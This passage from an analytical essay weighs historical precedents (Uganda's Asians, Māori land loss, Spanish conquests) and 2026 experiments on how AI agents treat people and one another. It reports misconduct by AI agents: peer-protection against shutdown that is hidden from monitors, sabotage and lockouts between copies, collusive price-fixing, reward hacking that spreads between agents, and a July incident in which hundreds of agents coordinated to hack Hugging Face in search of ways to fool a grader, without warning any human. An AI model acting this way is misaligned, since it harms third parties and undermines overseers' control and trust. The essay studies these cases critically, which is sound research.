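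Uganda as a whole would have been richer if it had not expelled its Asian residents. Salib and Goldstein's trade model treats each side as a single party that would have foreseen this loss and kept trading. But the people who decided on the expulsion got the Asians' property, and other Ugandans bore most of the loss. Fear of being next did not prevent the expulsion either, although that fear would have been justified, since Amin's government went on to kill a great many Ugandans. Human owners in a world run by AIs could be in a similar position to Uganda's Asians if a few AIs controlled the police and wanted to reward their supporters.

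Britain's landowners had a much gentler decline. In the 1870s, a few thousand families owned most of the country's land. Agriculture's share of national income fell from about a fifth in 1851 to about 6% in 1901, as factories grew and cheap grain arrived from America. The landowners became less important to the economy and also lost their control of politics. Many families sold their estates, a decline David Cannadine traces in *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990), but nobody seized their land. Guy Shrubsole, in *Who Owns England?* (2019), estimates that the aristocracy and gentry still own about 30% of England.

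Britain's landowners had advantages that Uganda's Asians lacked. They could block laws in the House of Lords until 1911, which gave them decades to move their money into shares and marry into new fortunes. Industrialists bought country houses too, so an attack on landed property would have threatened the new rich as well as the old. In much the same way, shared ownership between humans and AIs would make human property harder to separate from AI property. But the landowners were still taxed heavily, with the top rate of death duty rising from 8% in 1894 to 80% in 1949.

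In Ireland, then also under British rule, most large landlords were Protestants and most of their tenants were Catholics. After years of unrest, the government paid for tenants to buy the land. The landlords received compensation but, unlike many English landowning families, did not keep their estates. The same laws protected landlords in both countries, but the Irish landlords, who stood further outside the local culture, lost more.

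### Mass immigration

Immigration is the benign case closest to Barnett's analogy, because it adds adults who arrive with skills and values of their own. The migration of Soviet Jews to Israel fits especially well, since the newcomers were on average better educated than the people they joined. They increased Israel's population by 12% between 1990 and 1994. In *The Impact of Mass Migration on the Israeli Labor Market* (2001), the economist Rachel Friedberg found no sign that they had lowered the pay of Israelis in the occupations they entered.

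The effects of less skilled immigration are more disputed. In 1980, about 125,000 Cubans came to the United States in the Mariel boatlift, and the workers among them enlarged Miami's labour force by 7%. David Card (1990) found almost no effect on the wages of less skilled workers there. George Borjas (2017) looked only at men who had not finished high school and found that their wages had fallen by at least 10%. Even if Borjas is right, a pay cut for one group of workers is much less serious than what happened in Mexico or Uganda.

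These newcomers joined a functioning state that decided whether to admit them and could punish those who broke its laws. Israel also took in only 12 people for every 100 residents in those years, whereas Barnett's first scenario adds 900 AIs for every 100 residents.

In 1840, when Britain signed a treaty with Māori chiefs that promised to protect their land, New Zealand had about 2,000 Europeans and perhaps 80,000 Māori. By the early 1880s, settlers outnumbered Māori by about ten to one. The settlers' technological lead in war was limited, because Māori had muskets and built fortifications that repeatedly held off British troops. But the settlers came to control parliament and the courts. They confiscated more than a million hectares of Māori land after the wars of the 1860s and bought much more under laws they had written. By 1939, Māori held about 9% of the North Island and 1% of the South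 Island.

From the standpoint of human self-interest, New Zealand is the most worrying precedent for Barnett's scenarios. The settlers took control without being much more capable than the Māori or waging war on all of them. Many Māori traded profitably with settlers in the early years, and some fought on the government's side. Once the settlers were numerous enough to write the laws, the treaty gave Māori little protection. AIs could take control in a similar way if they acquired political rights and used them as a bloc, though they might lack the shared language, government and demand for land that the settlers already had.

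### How often a modest advantage leads to disaster

These cases can't show how often a modest advantage leads to such outcomes, because people choose the cases for their outcomes. Kokotajlo denies picking his conquerors to suit the argument. He already knew about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that there would be others like them in the same period, and found Afonso with a quick search. That is a small successful prediction, but Afonso was also selected by outcome, since Kokotajlo was searching for a conqueror who had succeeded.

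When someone at his talk asked about failures, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve other expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. If those count as failures, two out of 8 to 14 expeditions succeeded, or 14% to 25%. But most of the failed expeditions never reached an empire, so they provide little evidence about what would have happened if they had. The two successes were not independent either, since Pizarro seems to have copied Cortés. Dyck's review includes a different sort of failure, that of Pedro de Alvarado, who had fought under Cortés. He set out in 1534 to conquer the northern part of the Inca empire, lost many of his men in the snow of the Andes, and found that a rival Spaniard had got there first.

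The peaceful cases are also a biased sample, because historians write more about expulsions than about the years in which a government leaves a minority alone. Kenya and Tanzania put heavy pressure on their prosperous Asian minorities but did not expel them as Uganda did. A fair estimate would need a list of all the populations that have lived beside a somewhat stronger one, including the uneventful cases. The known cases do show that a modest advantage can be enough for one population to harm another, particularly when the weaker side is divided or in crisis, or when the stronger side controls the courts.

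### Other species and earlier humans

Some pessimists cite other species to argue that the less intelligent species ends up with whatever the more intelligent one doesn't want. Humans took over most of the chimpanzees' habitat, and *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species that made stone tools, is extinct. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that humans did not respect the property rights of dodos.

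The gap in ability is far larger in these examples, and in the comparison between humans and mice, than in Barnett's scenarios. The Incas captured Spanish horses and forced prisoners to make gunpowder, which no chimpanzee could have done.

Chimpanzees and dodos also had no way to negotiate. Grace (2023) makes Assadi's argument about ants in more detail in *We don't trade with ants*. She estimates that a million ants could sweep the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of food a day, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. People would also pay ants to leave the kitchen. AIs and humans can already talk to each other, so an inability to communicate would not stop them from making bargains.

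However, communication is partly a matter of intelligence. An ant would have to be much cleverer to understand the offer, remember it and keep its side of the deal. Grace also accepts that AIs may eventually do everything humans can, whereas ants will always fit into places that people can't. Her argument therefore shows why the comparison fails for AIs near human level, but it is less reassuring about later AIs.

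*Homo erectus* is weak evidence for another reason. The species could have died out without ever meeting the modern humans who supposedly replaced it. Its youngest known fossils, from Java, are more than 100,000 years old, and modern humans may not have reached the island by then.

The Neanderthals are a much closer parallel. They were probably not far behind modern humans in ability, and the two groups had children together, which is why most people outside Africa carry a little Neanderthal DNA. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after sharing Europe with modern humans for several thousand years. Researchers still disagree about how much violence, competition for food, climate and the Neanderthals' small numbers contributed. If a slight advantage was the cause, it took more than a hundred generations to drive them extinct, and the newcomers might have done little harm to a typical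 Neanderthal in his or her lifetime. AIs can multiply in months, so a similar advantage could take effect much faster.

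## Experiments on how AI models treat people and one another

There is no historical case of AIs living among people, but researchers can observe how today's models behave in staged conflicts. These models are the closest that anyone can test to the AIs Barnett describes, though they are not the same. Several experiments from 2026 bear on whether the AIs in his scenarios would be warlike, whether they would share, and whether they would side with other AIs.

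### Nuclear crises with AI leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, the two leaders announced their intentions, which they were free to ignore, and then simultaneously chose from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a nuclear action with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and only the side responsible knew it was accidental.

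At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The table covers each model's 14 appearances, with the game it played against a copy of itself counted as two.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Went as far as threatening a strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 4 | 1 |
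| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 2, both through the accident rule |

Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up. No model ever chose one of them, even when it was losing.

The game's rules probably explain much of the models' refusal to concede. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. One side's gain was the other's loss, so the two sides had little chance to make the deals described in Fearon's bargaining model. An AI model that refused to concede was playing to win, and its refusal is poor evidence of what it would do where peace served its goals better.

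No humans played the game, so it can't show whether people would have been more restrained. Payne cites two 2024 studies of older models. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. By Payne's account, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and responded strongly to how the researchers presented the scenario.

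GPT-5.2's behavior in Payne's games also depended on how the scenario was presented. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against other models and used tactical nuclear weapons in only one of six appearances. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and used nuclear weapons in every one. Only particular scenarios had deadlines, so their stories may account for part of the change. Still, anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would have thought it too timid to be dangerous. The change also fits the worry that trade between humans and AIs would break down if both sides knew when it would end.

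At the lowest levels of conflict, Claude Sonnet 4's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. At the middle levels, its actions went further than its announcements 70% of the time, and its opponents never learned to expect this. Byrnes warns against this kind of misplaced trust.

### Copies of one model with conflicting orders

AIs can also come into conflict when people give them ordinary instructions that clash. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test with three copies of the same model. Each copy had four hours to rewrite the same software in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Every model Anthropic tested soon assumed the other copies were obstructing it on purpose. The copies sabotaged one another's work, and in many runs one ended the dispute by locking the others out.

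Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. In many of the successful runs, the agents explained their conflicting orders, apologised, cleaned up the damage and asked for a human to step in.

The more capable Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, which qualifies what looks like rapid progress. An AI that behaved this way could be dangerous to live among, even if it apologised sincerely, because some of what it did before the truce might be impossible to undo.

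The test is also evidence against the idea that copies of a model will naturally cooperate. These copies had the same training and, as far as anyone knows, the same values. Yet different orders about which programming language to use were enough to make them work against each other, at least for a few hours. If AIs work for rival companies and governments, their orders will differ much more.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

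Most conflicts between neighbours are milder than this and concern things several people want to use. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared two arrangements for handling such conflicts, one in which a single AI agent served everybody and one in which each person had their own agent. Its 77 scenarios involved a shared computing budget, a queue of software changes, a clinic with a full calendar, and group orders and bookings. The study tested five models, though not all of them in every scenario, and most scenarios had 20 runs per arrangement.

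The table compares the single agent with teams whose members could message one another. For the budget and the software queue, it shows the value achieved as a share of the best possible. For the clinic, it shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who gave up the slot got another. The clinic figures are for cases where information about a patient arrived over several calls.

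| Task | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Computing budget | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Software queue | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Software queue | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 70% |
| Clinic | GPT-5.6-sol | 93% | 57% |

Few of these failures look like greed. In the budget task, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents did something in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen, which is fewer than two agents per team. In the group orders and bookings, one person made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of the runs, the agent placed the order before reading it. An AI judge also found at least one invented claim about people in 58% of the Opus 5 runs.

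Some agents helped themselves at others' expense. In the budget task, the GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually achieved more in total, because the agents removed less valuable work, but the people whose jobs were cancelled or cut back still lost out.

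Simple rules made the teams much more successful. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told the agents not to fob off urgent patients with alternatives, to act on information from relatives, and to finish each booking before ending the call. The success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 71% to 95%, above the 84% that a single agent had achieved. In the group orders, the researchers reran Opus 5 teams that had failed. With no changes, 46% of the reruns succeeded, compared with 73% when the system made agents read their messages before paying. The remedies differed from task to task, though, and putting one agent in charge of payment made hardly any difference.

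A single agent for everyone would usually be more efficient than billions of separate ones, but it would also hold the concentrated power that worries Carlsmith. The results with better rules suggest that many separate agents can share reasonably well. However, these agents all worked for people, and somebody had to write the rules. Agents that wanted the computing time for themselves might be much harder to organise.

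### Protecting another AI from shutdown

A coalition against humans would need AIs to put other AIs ahead of the people they work for. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues found behaviour that looks like a first step towards this. They gave eight models routine office tasks at an invented company. If a model did its task properly, the company would shut down or delete another AI. Nobody asked the model to help the other AI, and the only reason it was given to do so was a record of how the two had got on in the past.

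All eight models sometimes protected the other AI by disobeying instructions. They did so even when the record showed it had been uncooperative, and more often, at rates of up to 99%, when it had been a good partner. Dawn Song, who led the research, says in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompt never mentioned protecting a peer. Some models behaved well when they thought people were monitoring them but protected the other AI when they thought nobody was.

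Other models refused the task openly and gave ethical reasons. Open refusal also interferes with human control, but much less seriously, because an employer knows about it and can give the job to someone else.

Another team repeated the experiments with five of the eight models and found the same main pattern, although the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original rates by more than 20 percentage points. The team also replaced the AI with a human employee who would be fired after a bad evaluation, and kept everything else the same. The four models in this version protected the human about as often as they had protected the AI, and the difference was not statistically significant.

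Whether a model is loyal to AIs or to its colleagues matters because the two loyalties would have opposite effects on a coalition of AIs against humans. A model that protects only AIs already treats humans as a separate group. If it instead protects anyone it has worked well with, it would favour friends over strangers, and some of those friends would be human. Most people would consider that a fairly ordinary fault in a neighbour. It might even be a safeguard, since an AI loyal to its human colleagues would be hard to recruit into a plot against them.

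The experiment had only about 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship, so any one comparison could easily miss a gap of 15 percentage points. It also never made the models choose between a human and an AI, as members of a coalition would have to.

*Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by Potter's team, describes a test that does force a choice, because the model has room to save only another AI or the research data or personal papers of a human it trusts equally. The two losses are still not quite equal, so a model that saved the AI every time might simply think that being deleted is worse than losing one's tax records.

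Treating humans and AIs equally also does nothing to solve the problem of oversight. Kulveit's case against a conspiracy depends on AIs checking one another's work properly. An AI inspector that is lenient with another AI lets misconduct through, even if it would be just as lenient with a human. Companies could reduce the danger by using inspectors that have never worked with the AIs they inspect, though some models in the experiments protected even a bad partner.

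### Cooperation against outsiders

AIs can act together against others without being loyal to one another. In another of Anthropic's experiments, between three and eight agents sold the same goods, had the same wholesale costs, and each tried to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began fixing prices almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every way of sending messages, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list of prices.

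Carlsmith had worried about AIs that cooperate just by predicting one another, and the second version comes close to this. The victims would be customers, who could be humans or other AIs. Human companies fix prices too, and competition authorities often catch them by finding messages between them. If AI sellers don't need messages, the authorities would have to infer collusion from prices alone, which would make it much harder to prove in court.

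But very similar agents can also fail together. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents could talk to one another, but they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which left everyone worse off. The copies chose alike, as some writers expect, but this did not lead them to cooperate.

Groups of agents were also bad at pooling what they knew. Anthropic gave four agents a decision, such as whom to hire, and divided the important facts among them. A single agent with all the facts got nearly every case right. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups of other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. Groups failed when agents kept a decisive fact to themselves or gave way to the majority. A conspiracy run by agents like these would make a lot of mistakes, which would give people some protection, but the result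 for Mythos 5 suggests that this protection may not last long.

### A preference for AI-written text

Models may also disadvantage people without meaning to help anyone. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several open models descriptions of consumer products, scientific papers and films, some written by humans and some by AIs, and asked the models to choose between the items. The models tended to choose the items described by AIs. A small group of human judges showed a weaker preference for those items, so better writing probably doesn't explain the whole effect. All the models tested are now old.

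In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Xu, Li and Jiang found a similar bias in decisions that matter more to people. Models favored résumés they had written themselves over those written by humans or other models. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. Simple countermeasures reduced the bias by more than half.

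A model's preference for its own writing over a rival model's is a weak basis for a coalition of AIs, because it divides AIs from one another as well as from people. Job applicants can also cross this line easily by asking the right AI to rewrite their résumés, whereas the ethnic lines in Caselli and Coleman's theory are hard to cross.

The bias could still do people a lot of harm. If AIs came to make most decisions about hiring, lending and buying, anyone who couldn't afford the right model, or didn't want to use it, would be at a small disadvantage each time. No single decision would look unfair, and the person might never learn why they had stopped getting offers.

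### How cheating spreads between agents

Barnett observed that people imitate cheating when it works. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether AI agents do the same. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and recorded the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. About 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem and run tests on its code. One test was faulty, so a correct program would always fail it. An honest agent could hand in correct code despite the failed test, or stop and report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer needed to pass the test, which the instructions clearly forbade.

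Agents that worked alone cheated 7% of the time. In the main experiments, agents worked in teams and could read a record of what their teammates had submitted. The next table shows how often these agents cheated depending on how many successful cheats they could see in the record.

| Model | No cheats in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
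| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it could see a teammate's successful cheat.

The first column for gpt-5.6-luna is so high partly because the agents were told, in one sentence, that the system would accept any code that passed the tests. Among agents working alone who received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who worked in a team with an empty record and did not receive it. Many of the agents seem to have taken this description of the checking system as permission to cheat.

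Agents copy a teammate's cheat partly because it shows them how to cheat, not only because cheating seems permitted. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read every submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. In another, when agents read a note in the record that an audit had reversed the approval of a cheat and that the cheater had been penalised, the share that copied it fell from 96% to 68%.

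The earlier calculation about when a crime is worth committing assumed that catching criminals deters others, but these agents also learned how to commit crimes from news of those that had been detected. Misconduct could therefore remain common even if an AI police force caught nearly all of it, if other AIs could read the evidence. However, these agents had no personal reason to fear a penalty. An AI that could lose its savings and licence might have taken the audit more seriously.

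Early warnings from honest agents greatly reduced cheating. When agents saw one cheat and no warning, 61 of 80 cheated. After one warning in the team chat, 12 did, and after two warnings, 2 did. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning. This somewhat supports Byrnes's view that institutions need people who will go to some trouble to uphold norms, and suggests that those people need to speak up before cheating is rewarded.

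Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and placed one cheater in each. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Across the networks, agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On a second problem, however, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

A population of AIs could therefore go wrong after training. In these experiments, agents that were mostly honest on their own became mostly dishonest because of what they read, without any further training. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed honest, which shows that this isn't inevitable. But it was the only Anthropic model in the experiments, and Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier version of Claude Opus copied teammates' cheating much more often than an OpenAI model did.

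### The limits of staged tests

The agents in these experiments had nothing to gain or lose once a run was over. The models in Payne's games kept no territory, and no court punished the models that protected another AI. An agent with nothing at stake after the run can't weigh rebellion against peace as the AIs in Carlsmith's framework do, so these experiments provide very little evidence about whether property, wages or the threat of punishment would keep an AI peaceful.

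The experiments also provide little evidence of lasting goals. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen a successful cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. But when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%, little more than the comparison group's 32%. The cheating seems to have depended mostly on what the agent could see at the time. That would make such misconduct easier to stop, although it might persist in agents that remember everything for months.

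Small details of a test can greatly change the result, as the sentence about accepting code did. According to Fortune, research by Google DeepMind suggested that much of the earlier evidence of models resisting their own shutdown came from the wording of the prompts. In the tests by Potter's team, the model's stored memories contained only its history with the other AI, so it might reasonably have inferred that this history was supposed to affect its behavior.

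Researchers design these situations to bring out bad behaviour, and nobody knows how common similar situations will be, so rates such as 95% or 99% are not estimates of how often AIs would behave this way in ordinary life. Comparisons within an experiment are more reliable. When two groups of agents differ only in one line of text and behave very differently, that line is almost certainly the cause. Some of these causes will certainly occur outside the laboratory, since real workplaces have deadlines, careless instructions and colleagues who cut corners. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents took unauthorised actions to help one another in a situation that no researcher had staged.

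Models can also notice that a test is staged. In 16 runs of the follow-up by Potter's team, agents inspected the file that supposedly contained the other AI and found it almost empty. In two of those runs, the agent also found the program that made the file look real. The researchers saw no major change in behaviour, but slightly superhuman AIs would presumably notice such staging more often.

This makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret than bad behaviour. A model that sabotages its neighbours in a staged conflict is willing to do so in at least some circumstances, but one that behaves perfectly may either be decent or have recognised the test. Karnofsky expects AIs that wanted power to behave well until they had a real chance of winning, which a laboratory can't safely offer them. Researchers could make the stakes more realistic by letting agents keep money, memories and a reputation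 for months at a time. This would at least show whether having something to lose makes them treat their neighbours better.

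## Observed conduct of large groups of AI agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to do this. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents "acting offensively without authorization". The agents left a detailed record of their messages and reasoning.

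OpenAI published its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) came out the same day. For this second account, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They drew on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought. METR took no payment, but OpenAI let the researchers use its models free of charge.

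### How the agents came to work together

In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret code. Its makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't lead to the code. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, intending each to work alone.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could read it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting on this improvised message board, and by 13 July about 1,200 had used it. Most of them were stuck, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198, out of 898 in the test, that none of its models had ever solved.

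The agents soon worked out how to produce the secret code for any task without solving it, and could have submitted it for full marks. But some had read the paper describing the test and believed that the grader would also check how they had found the code. OpenAI's version made no such check, but the agents spent days looking for ways to fool the grader. That search led them to attack Hugging Face, mainly because they hoped to learn there how the grader worked.

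On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and shared them. The next day, hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join an attack on Hugging Face. About 700 took part, counting those that did supporting work such as looking for credentials. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined, though some may have done so only briefly. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

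Early on 12 July, many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, suddenly stopped running, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Other agents then attacked OpenAI's own research systems, and OpenAI didn't connect the two events until 20 July.

### Leaders, rules and volunteers

The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and far more time to work on it. The newcomer called itself PHASEONE[big] (the investigators had to conceal part of the name). Nobody had given it any authority, but it split the search for a way to fool the grader into several projects and assigned agents to them. At first it sent about 20% of all assignments on the board, and later about 5%, as other coordinators took over. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found 9 that had received work that traced back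 to it.

The agents also developed rules that let any of them ask the others to hold off or veto a plan. When the agent responsible for a shared file went silent and the file disappeared, a second agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and then restored the file. The first agent later returned and thanked the second. Another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan and went ahead when none did. Agents still sometimes overwrote one another's work or ignored requests to stop.

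On 13 July, at least 19 agents adopted digital signatures to prove their identities after one agent accidentally posted under another's name. For more than four days before that, the agents had been following orders identified only by the poster's name, which anyone on the board could have typed.

This organisation made the agents more capable. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. It also spread the board's mistaken theory about the grader. An agent that ignored the theory and simply handed in the code would have passed, but the group had still not found a general way to fool the grader by the end of the period studied.

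Some experiments required an agent to risk its own task, for example by ending its run early so that the others could see what the grader did next. PHASEONE[big] had recruiters look for agents with little time left, and the recruiters were sometimes pushy. One volunteer tried to trigger a crash at another agent's request and never reported back. Another reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational," and agreed to stop even though it had a very large budget left.

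That agent believed it had already spoiled its chances by seeing the secret code too early, so it thought it was giving up very little. The agent that had first proposed these experiments cancelled its own when it judged the risk to its task too high. Still, many agents shared discoveries that did not improve their own scores, and the investigators noticed no agents benefiting from others' work without contributing.

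In Carlsmith's framework for takeover, an AI compares joining a coalition with its best peaceful alternative. An agent with an impossible task had almost no honest way to score well, which may be why the stuck agents dominated the board. But those agents also kept searching for longer, and OpenAI found that the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to end up on the board. The figures are consistent with either explanation.

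### Doubts, and the failure to warn anyone

Agents often recognised that hacking Hugging Face was not part of their task, and a few refused to join in. One decided that the other agents' activity was malicious and that it should stay away. OpenAI also found agents that took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

In one case, an agent wanted to send a researcher a polite email asking for access to a dataset, using a computer system that the agents had hacked. It asked the board for permission, and another agent vetoed the email as an attempt to manipulate a real person. The first agent obeyed, but the break-in continued.

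Doubts rarely changed what an agent did. One noted that the attack was outside its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another stopped because it thought it shouldn't harm a real company, but when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated the message as authorisation. In Vaid's experiments, cheating spread in a similar way once agents had seen a teammate get away with it.

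The investigators found no attempt to warn a human. An automated search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that had considered it. Some thought reporting was not their job, or saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one. Others posted warnings on the message board, as if it were the proper authority.

An AI classifier examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and could list several motives for each. It found an interest in the grader in 97 and a wish to help other agents in 21. The agents hardly ever considered telling a human, so very few can have chosen between AIs and humans. *How on earth did OpenAI train a model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that the vast majority of the agents "explicitly chose loyalty to other AI agents over humans", but the transcripts don't support such a strong reading. Although the effect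 on Hugging Face was the same, a failure to think of telling a human might be easier to correct than disloyalty.

The agents also made little effort to hide from people. Their research into falsifying their own records targeted the automated grader, though a few agents disguised malicious files with harmless descriptions. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* points out that a definition of collusion based on secrecy would not cover this incident. As long as humans are more powerful than AIs, the most frightening kinds of cooperation would have to be secret, and these agents did not attempt cooperation of that kind.

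### What one case can establish

The July incident shows that hundreds of AI agents can find one another, divide up work and pursue a forbidden project for days, although nobody asked them to cooperate. Like a medical case report on one patient, a single incident can't show how common such behavior is, and usually can't show what caused it.

It is much weaker evidence of how often this would happen. If "tens of thousands" of agents means at least 20,000, then no more than 6% found the board and no more than 3.5% joined the attack. Over 90% of the agents already on the board joined. The 3.5% figure depends on how many agents had an impossible task and enough time to find the others, while the 90% figure covers only a group that was already cheating together.

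The cause is uncertain because several unusual conditions occurred together, including impossible tasks, long running times, weak safeguards and a shared system that the agents could misuse. OpenAI calls this an "outlier scenario", a description that serves its interests, though it also calls the incident a "warning shot". Under the terms of the investigation, the outside researchers did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

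The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to leave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and the investigators couldn't rule out that some of them lied. The counts of messages are therefore more reliable than the accounts of motives, which include the reassuring finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people.

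### How much it resembled a coalition against humans

In July, the agents believed strangers almost at once, which made it easy for them to join forces. Kulveit had doubted that AIs could trust one another enough to conspire. This trust would also have made the group easy to disrupt, since a false order from a human might well have worked.

Somebody at OpenAI would have had to take the board seriously to plant a false order. One team had seen agents using an earlier board in late May. In June, staff traced an alert to a test in which agents were using that board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI wiped the board on 6 July while repairing the system, and by 8 July agents had built another. The company says its existing monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, but that monitoring was not running on these tests.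 Kulveit expected companies to oversee their AIs quite well, but OpenAI had good oversight tools and didn't use them where they mattered most.

The strongest reason to doubt that this was a step towards a coalition against humans is that the July agents were trying to raise their test scores, and Hugging Face happened to be in the way. Their situation was also about the easiest possible for cooperation, because one agent could succeed with a trick for fooling the grader without leaving less for the rest, as with the ideas in Jones's growth model. Members of a coalition that seized land or money would have to decide who got what. In Anthropic's experiment with conflicting orders, copies of one model sabotaged each other over much smaller stakes.

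The agents were also closely related, with about 95% running on a single internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the internal model "to advance persistence and multiagent collaboration" while the earlier message boards existed. Agents sometimes used improvised channels of this kind during training, and the training reinforced the habit. OpenAI had therefore partly trained the agents to cooperate, although nobody asked them to do so in July.

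*Liquid intelligence* discusses a different explanation, that AI agents cooperate because they are copies of the same model. In games where players can contribute to a common fund, AI models cooperate much more when they know that they are playing against themselves, and the post reports the same result with GPT-5.6 Sol. If training is the main cause, developers could train agents to cooperate less, although they would be reluctant to give up a skill that makes agents useful. If agents cooperate because they are copies, the danger would be greatest in an economy that ran on very few models.

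Some evidence suggests that agents don't need to run on the same model for this conduct to occur. The AI Village is a long-running project in which 27 agents, each using a different model, share a group chat and have internet access. According to *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*, many of the patterns that surprised people in July had been visible there for quite a while. The organisers wrote this after the incident, when such patterns are easier to see.

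After the incident, OpenAI built a new test and found that the model's tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that customers' versions use. These safeguards are a large improvement for today's products, but they would be less reassuring in Barnett's first scenario. If only one in a million of his 72 billion AIs behaved like the July agents, that would still be 72,000 AIs, 60 times the number that used the board.

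The problem extended beyond OpenAI's research model. In its *Incident Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents it was testing had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports 19 actions in 10 of 122 test runs in late July, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. None caused real harm. The agents had open access to the internet and some of their safety filters were off, so these tests are also weak evidence about ordinary use. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped the summer's incidents together although they involved different failures.

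In their selfishness, the July agents look more like the bad neighbours Byrnes described than the coalition Barnett feared. They had no quarrel with anyone at Hugging Face, but they broke in because it might help them and they didn't care enough about its owners to refrain.

### Ordinary use

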